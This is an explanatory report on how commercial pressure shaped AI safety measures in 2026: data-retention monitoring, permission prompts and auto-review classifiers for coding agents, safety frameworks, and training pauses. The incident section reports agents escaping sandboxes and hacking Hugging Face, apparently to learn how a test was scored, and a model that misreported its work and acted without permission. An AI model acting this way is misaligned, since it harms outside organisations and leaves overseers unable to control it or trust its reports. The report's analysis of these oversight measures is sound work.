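When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that it would keep all requests and answers from this model and Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, for at least 30 days. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. For businesses, the rule overrode zero data retention, even if they reached the models through another company's cloud service, because the policy applies wherever the models are sold. Businesses could keep their existing terms if they stayed on older models. Anthropic promised to delete the records automatically after 30 days unless it needed them for a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. It also promised not to train its models on them.

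The company wrote in a report that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The formal models of a race describe much the same situation.

Some customers supported the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the company's announcement, includes endorsements, chosen by Anthropic, from the heads of security at the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe.

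The cloud companies that resell Claude had the awkward task of telling customers that a supplier, Anthropic, would now hold their data. In *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, a technology forum discussion, TomAnthony quotes Amazon's warning that the data of customers who opted in would leave Amazon's security boundary. *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), an online commentary, reports second-hand that Microsoft, which also resells the model, told its employees the day after the launch not to use it for work.

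OpenAI was asking for less data retention at the time. For two of its models on Amazon's service, only traffic flagged by a classifier could be stored, for up to 30 days, according to Amazon documentation quoted in the same discussion. This protects the privacy of nearly all harmless requests, but the stored data can't reveal a pattern made up entirely of unflagged requests.

Anthropic had warned about a competitor declining to follow its lead. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI went further in August by announcing its own form of zero data retention, which it now offers to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

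### What Anthropic gave up

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from businesses that could not use the models with sensitive information, and notes that it followed OpenAI's move. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the replacement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. More than 100 customers took part, including the largest American banks.

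Under the new system, a business still has to keep its records for 30 days, but it can store them in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the records for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds any, the business receives an alert with details of the conversation and decides how to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Metz reports that its staff will not be able to see the related data.

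The design preserves most of what Anthropic had argued for, because the software can still compare requests made weeks apart. Human review has changed more, because the person who checks flagged conversations will now work for the customer if the customer chooses fully automated scanning. Anthropic says human reviewers are valuable because they confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. A bank's staff may understand the conversation better and have permission to read it, but they might hesitate to report a colleague or an embarrassing breach, and a small company may have nobody to do the job. The announcement does not say whether the scans can connect suspicious activity at one company with activity at another.

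Until the replacement system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An early version did not arrive until 23 November, so the company had no stored records for those customers for about 12 weeks. Classifiers that judge single exchanges could still catch some misuse, but Anthropic says they are not enough to catch the most sophisticated kinds. Eligible customers may be less likely than most to attack anyone, but thieves can steal their passwords.

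Anthropic does not charge for the system, and customers pay only their cloud provider's storage fees, which the company expects to be "immaterial". The loss of sales while the rule was in force is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October discusses the retention problem. He lists the problem among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, but nobody has published a figure for its effect alone. The rule applied in full for two of that quarter's three months. Revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, so a 1% loss would have been about $170 million.

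Few decisions by AI companies come with better evidence of commercial pressure. Anthropic had a safeguard in use, said why it was needed, predicted that it would hurt sales, and changed it after customers complained. But many of those customers had legal duties of confidentiality, and a provider with no interest in profit would have faced the same objections from the banks among them. OpenAI's offer gave customers an alternative, but it does not fully explain the change, since Bloomberg had already reported in August that Anthropic was working on a new system. The temporary waiver looks more like a concession to the market, because Anthropic granted it before it had a replacement for the old safeguard.

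OpenAI is testing a stronger form of privacy that it calls private inference. It would hide customers' requests and the model's answers from OpenAI even while its computers process them. A monitor could presumably still run inside the system, but OpenAI's staff would depend on the customer to tell them what it found.

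## Human approval of coding agents

Coding agents already rely on a more basic safeguard, the customer's approval. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the customer's own computer. A permission prompt pauses the agent before an action so that the person at the keyboard can allow or refuse it. The prompt uses almost none of the developer's computing power, but it takes the customer's time. An agent that keeps stopping is worth less, so the developer has a reason to remove the prompt.

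### What a prompt costs

Suppose a task takes 100 actions, the agent needs 20 seconds for each, and a person needs ten seconds to read and approve each one. Without prompts, the task takes 33 minutes. With a prompt for every action it takes 50, and the person spends 17 of those minutes approving. The cost rises quickly for someone who runs several agents at once, each on its own task:

| Agents at once | Time to finish without prompts | Time to finish with prompts | Time the person spends approving |
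|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 minutes | 50 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 33 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 6 | 33 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 12 | 33 minutes | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |

A person who does nothing but approve actions can keep three agents busy, and adding more agents only lengthens the queue for approval. The table also assumes that the person never looks away. If someone checked the screen every ten minutes and approved one action each time, a single task would take more than 16 hours.

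### Claude Code's automatic mode

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company worried about "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve, much as Uber's safety driver stopped watching the road.

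Users could already avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each new capability, or by switching off permission checks altogether. Anthropic considers switching them off unsafe in most situations. It has recorded its own agents deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and trying to alter a production database.

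Automatic mode hands most approvals to a classifier, which works as a cascade much like Anthropic's misuse classifiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. For other actions, a language model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block, and errs on the side of blocking.
3. If the answer is yes, the same model reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision.
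4. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

Anthropic tested the quick check alone and the two checks together:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
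| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses two and a half times as many real dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to make the mode less disruptive. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The company also rejected several other designs. A classifier that reasoned about every action would have cost more. One that received Claude's explanations did worse on the dangerous cases, and those explanations might have led it to make a bad decision. A version that received only Claude's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had clearly asked for. Anthropic gave up some protection by rejecting it too, though few people would keep using a safeguard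 that overrules their explicit instructions.

Anthropic acknowledged that automatic mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It recommended the mode to people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, and advised against relying on it for important infrastructure.

### From an option to the default

Five months later, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were by then approving 97% of prompts and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

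If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. The company's better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

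The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands when they were fresh. Some may not have understood the command. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a study of how developers work with coding agents, cites earlier research showing that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful, so the 13.6% refusal rate is probably too low for ordinary use. But developers would have to refuse dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

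Keeping the prompt as a second check would have added almost no protection in this experiment, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Prompts also take up people's time. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and each approval takes ten seconds, people who perform like the testers will spend about 20 hours on approvals for each dangerous action they stop.

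Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and because it excludes unflagged sessions.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the change. It reports that business customers who adopted automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), though this may be because keener users adopted it first. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computation, so it now pays for a check that customers used to do themselves, presumably because it expects them to prefer the product.

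### How supervision changes with experience

Many users were manually approving fewer actions well before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

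Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. At the time, Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some of the change may come from people setting up the tool the way they had always wanted it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

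Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that few interruptions were about safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), or because they found it slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five common reasons that Anthropic lists specifically concerns danger. Interrupting also works only if the user reacts before the damage is complete, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second.

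Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit if lawmakers agreed, but its later experiment with the testers supports the claim.

### A company that doubled its output

People can also check an agent's work after it has finished. At most software companies, a colleague reviews each pull request before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this kind of review at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

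The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5 by the end of the study. Company-wide trends account for the rest of the doubling. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use it.

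| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company had also gained developers, so the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. If the figures are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

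Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. But there was more code than people had time to read. The officer's target counted completed pull requests, so it did not reflect the resulting loss of review.

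The loss caused no obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written code did not seem to need disproportionately more bug fixes soon afterwards. But these measures do not capture service failures, undiscovered security holes, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also did not limit its spending on AI tools, so its gains in output were probably larger than most companies could expect.

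*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader survey of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, found a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

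### A lost check or an empty one

The decline in human approval may mean that demand for speed removed a check that worked, or that people had been approving without looking, so automation replaced a check that existed only in form. Which interpretation is right seems to differ between permission prompts and code review.

For permission prompts, the experiment with the testers favours the second interpretation. But the prompts may have been an ineffective check partly because of how developers designed them. Users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans Claude presented. Users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, but the rejections show that people read what they are asked to approve when the question seems worth their time. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its business customers' agents are irreversible. If software could reliably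 identify those, a task of 100 actions would need about one prompt.

For code review, the first interpretation fits better. A written comment is good evidence that someone read the code, and the share of pull requests that received one fell by almost half as output grew. But about half of all pull requests were approved without comment even before the increase, so part of the old system may have been a formality too.

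A better experiment on prompts would plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in developers' own projects and vary how often the agent asks for approval. If people caught most of the imitations at five prompts a day but few at 100, approval worked until there were too many prompts. If they missed most of them at both rates, approval was providing little protection. The results should also be reported for each person, because some people may be much more careful than the average. Someone who would have caught 95% of dangerous commands is worse off with a classifier that catches 89%, even if most users are safer.

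Anthropic could also assign willing users at random to manual or automatic mode and measure the damage in all their sessions. For code review, a company could plant known faults in pull requests and see whether reviewers find fewer as their workload grows. Such evidence is scarce. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise.

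### Fewer prompts in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows that a developer can keep human approval but require it much less often. By default, Codex works in a sandbox on the customer's computer. It can edit files and run commands in the project folder without approval, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Requests for approval go to the user unless the customer turns on an automatic reviewer.

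*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. At that rate, a task of 100 actions requires about seven approvals, and one person in the earlier example could supervise nearly 30 agents instead of three.

OpenAI's staff still found this too disruptive. Some users switched the sandbox off, and a sizeable minority wrote rules so broad that they removed much of its protection. Trębacz and colleagues also give a commercial reason for change, which is that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. In their example, the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the other seven, and only three reached a person.

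The reviewer caught 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. This figure is not comparable with the 83% that Claude Code's classifier caught, because Anthropic tested the classifier on real cases. The 99% approval rate is higher than the rate at which Claude Code's users approved prompts, which is another reason not to treat frequent approval as proof of inattention.

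By April 2026, automatic review accounted for most use of Codex's desktop app within OpenAI, measured in tokens. Customers still had to choose it, and OpenAI warned in its documentation that the extra model calls could add to their usage. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, followed Anthropic in making its own automatic reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of conversations in that mode include at least one interruption.

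## Company safety policies and the delays of 2026

A permission prompt checks an agent that a developer has already trained and released. Frontier developers govern training and release with safety frameworks, which are published policies on the safeguards they require at each level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added clauses about what they may do if their rivals are less careful. Yet in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, both companies stopped or postponed some of their own work.

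### Safeguards tied to capability

A safety framework is a set of conditional promises by an AI company. The company lists the dangers that worry it, such as help with biological weapons, and decides which capabilities would make a model a serious threat. It then tests each new model for those capabilities. If a model has them, the company must add certain safeguards before going further, and if it can't, it must weaken the model or hold it back.

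Anthropic published the first such policy and modelled its levels on the safety rules of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at the second level might give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search, according to Infobae. The third level requires filters and stronger protection against theft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels that serve the same purpose.

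This arrangement suits companies because they pay for a safeguard only once their models are dangerous enough to need it. It also lets people agree on the rules before a launch date is at stake, as Anthropic had done before it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But each company writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and can change both.

### Two clauses about competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the release has changed the risk, judge that its own adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

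OpenAI reasons that safeguards do less good when attackers can use another model. Suppose 100 people a year seek a model's help with an attack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of them. If all 100 can switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent no attacks, but its customers still put up with false alarms. If 30 of the 100 only try ChatGPT, however, relaxing the safeguards to stop 80% would let four or five more of those 30 succeed. The argument therefore depends on how easily attackers switch, which OpenAI would have to estimate.

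One objection is that the least careful developer ends up setting the standard. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its standard can fall, but a company could keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than a rival with no safeguards.

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving its safeguards, along with regular reports on risk.

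Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to restrict only itself while competitors moved ahead quickly. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, told the magazine he worried that under a policy with fewer fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without any single moment that would set off an alarm.

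A promise that depends on rivals may also never take effect. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every competitor did the same. The newsletter Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would always refuse.

OpenAI's clause depends on a public event, a rival's release, but Anthropic's depends on whether it has a significant lead, which is hard to establish when the top scores on Epoch AI's index overlap and the leader changes every seven weeks or so. A company could honestly believe that it was never far enough ahead to stop. Still, Anthropic's clause follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which the safety a leader can maintain is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

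### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

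Other companies had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, which it found by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their models, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test. These accounts describe faulty isolation but give no evidence that anyone rejected a better-isolated environment to save money or time. Competition may have hurried all four companies, but they were also all new to testing agents this capable, which explains the failures about as well.

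In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, thought OpenAI had its priorities backwards because it seemed to assume that it had to do the training and should then try to minimise incidents. Heelan said OpenAI should train only if it could guarantee not to interfere with other businesses, and that if this was hard to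 guarantee, that was OpenAI's problem.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for later versions.

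Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model would not have been good for users and called the decision to cancel it part of the normal course of business. He may well be right, which makes the cancellation weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice. Customers will complain or leave if their agent exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI would have had a harder choice if the fault had harmed only people who were not its customers.

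OpenAI also published plans for approving future training. Staff would have to write a structured argument that a training run was safe, record dissenting views, and get approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The company calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation, an aspiration because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI.

### Anthropic's announcement in November

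On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided it needed better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

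Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic had also set up restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Before it uses a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses how the algorithm would affect safety and monitorability, the question critics raised about Astra's loops.

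Anthropic will also wait 14 days after finishing a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Research on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human guidance. He also wants the law to slow down every frontier developer.

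Scripps News reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had probably told investors about the postponed training five weeks earlier. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company said it had recently chosen to delay the pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same delay, and the dates are consistent, although Amodei's essay also gives alignment as a reason.

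The disclosure appeared among the risks to the business, where Anthropic warned that its safety measures could reduce its revenue and "slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also warned that it might be unable to train competitive models if it failed to direct its computing power effectively, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Computing power is limited, and any computer that runs a monitor or an alignment experiment is unavailable for training or serving customers, so safety work costs more than the electricity it uses.

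Anthropic also listed the opposite danger, that developing its models too fast for its safeguards could hurt the business by leading to accidents, new regulations or damage to its reputation. Even an accident at a rival could hurt Anthropic by turning the public against the whole industry. An investor who took both warnings seriously would want Anthropic and its competitors to spend something on safety.

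Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk in its prospectus, before its shares were listed, and as leadership afterwards. The two descriptions are compatible, since accepting a delay would not show much leadership if it carried no risk for the company. The prospectus is better evidence than the later document that the delay really happened, because a company can face legal claims over a false statement in a prospectus.

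### What the delays cost

No company has published the cost of its delays, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough upper estimate for the pretraining delay. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, a rate of about 19% every six weeks. If every later model arrived six weeks late and all growth depended on new models, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or about $2.6 billion a quarter based on the third quarter's $16.8 billion.

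The true figure is probably much lower, because existing models also attract new customers and Anthropic's staff and chips can do other profitable work during a delay. If new models accounted for 25% of the growth, the loss would be about $700 million per quarter. The loss would also start only on the date the delayed model would have gone on sale, and growth may have slowed by then.

Moving staff is cheap by comparison. If 100 specialists each cost $1 million a year (an invented but generous figure), together they cost about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company loses more because those specialists are no longer working on capabilities.

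The amount of work lost to the 14-day wait depends on how much better each new model is at research. Researchers lose about one day of work at the new speed if the model makes them 10% faster than the previous model did, and a week if it doubles their speed.

The August pauses probably cost little in sales, because both companies released important models in early September. The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold alongside a predecessor less than two months old. If it had raised OpenAI's sales by 5% for the two months before a replacement was ready, cancelling it would have cost about 0.8% of a year's revenue.

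Anthropic's earlier delay of Mythos may have been a bigger setback than any of these. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back from February to June. He also considers six weeks substantial, because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six to 12 months.

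### Who can check

Outsiders can see whether a company releases a product, but they can't see when it starts a training run:

| Decision | Length | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks | Only the company's statements |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks | Only the company's statements |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | Until it has better safeguards | Only the company's statements |
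| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Permanent for that version | Whether the model goes on sale |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining (announced in October and November) | At least six weeks | A similar statement in the prospectus |
| Anthropic waits before using new models to improve others (November) | 14 days for each model | Only the company's statements |

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The 14-day rule depends even more on trust, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could make that decision, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the model.

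In a LessWrong forum discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be busy with the later stages of their training. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. The risk of exposure does deter an outright lie, but it would be a weaker deterrent if Anthropic had planned the delay partly for ordinary reasons, since few employees may know the mix of motives.

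Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so customers had little reason to notice any restraint. But a delay in pretraining should not affect sales until the next generation is due, so the releases are weak evidence that the delay is fake, though they do show that Anthropic put off the lost sales until after its stock market debut.

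Anthropic may be able to delay its next model further. It finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If it can improve and sell these while delaying the next one, a six-week delay will matter less than Amodei suggests.

### METR's finding on Anthropic's pace

The information about those models comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. This was the closest look outsiders have had at the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let it use the company's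 models for free.

The estimate is based mainly on an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause and attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.

The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

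If the central estimate is right, Anthropic is working at twice its old pace and makes 104 weeks' worth of progress in a year. It would still make 92 weeks' worth if it stopped all work for six weeks, and the six-week delay has postponed only one stage of one model. The delay could still be valuable if the company uses it to finish security work that has to come before training, but it does not return development to the speed of 2025.

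METR's work also shows how much the finding that a safety threshold has been met depends on who does the measuring. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

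No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic could defend either answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the later findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its wording for commercial reasons, but a company has an interest in finding itself just below a threshold if crossing it would require costly precautions.

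Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. Competition limited outside oversight here even though Anthropic had invited it, and the safety reason for the redactions is hard to separate from the commercial one.

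### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. This suggests that investors did not expect the delay to seriously harm the company. Tech Trenches gives a rise of about 7%, which was the figure during the morning.

The rise may have had causes other than investors' approval of caution. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes after the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) links the addition to a rise of about 11% on the previous trading day and a further 3% before Monday's opening. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN lists MSCI's decision, new recommendations from several banks, and some investors' relief at Amodei's plans as reasons for the rise.

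The shares were also volatile, falling to $73.85 on 25 November and closing at $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic had delayed a training run. The price suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, but it can't show how much they thought the delay would cost.

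### The "race to the top"

Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He does not deny that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

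Amodei's best example is safety frameworks. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that other developers published their own within months of Anthropic's. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But the timing does not show that recruitment caused either decision. Governments and researchers were also asking for frameworks, and OpenAI made its promise while under heavy criticism over Hugging Face.

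Amodei concedes that a leading company influences others more strongly but also speeds up the whole field. In thezvi, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore sets off two races, one to build more powerful AI and one to build it responsibly. He considers that a bad bargain because he believes even the most responsible practice is inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can encourage good practice without being in the lead. In Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, AI safety commentator Liron Shapira also objects that when a company known for its concern about safety builds powerful AI, it makes building it seem acceptable for anybody.

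Anthropic's early history supports both sides. Amodei says the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, partly because it did not want to start a race. Its restraint did not prevent a race, because OpenAI's launch started one. In 2026, Anthropic gave much the same reason for no longer promising to pause alone. But Anthropic also helped speed up the race once it had begun.

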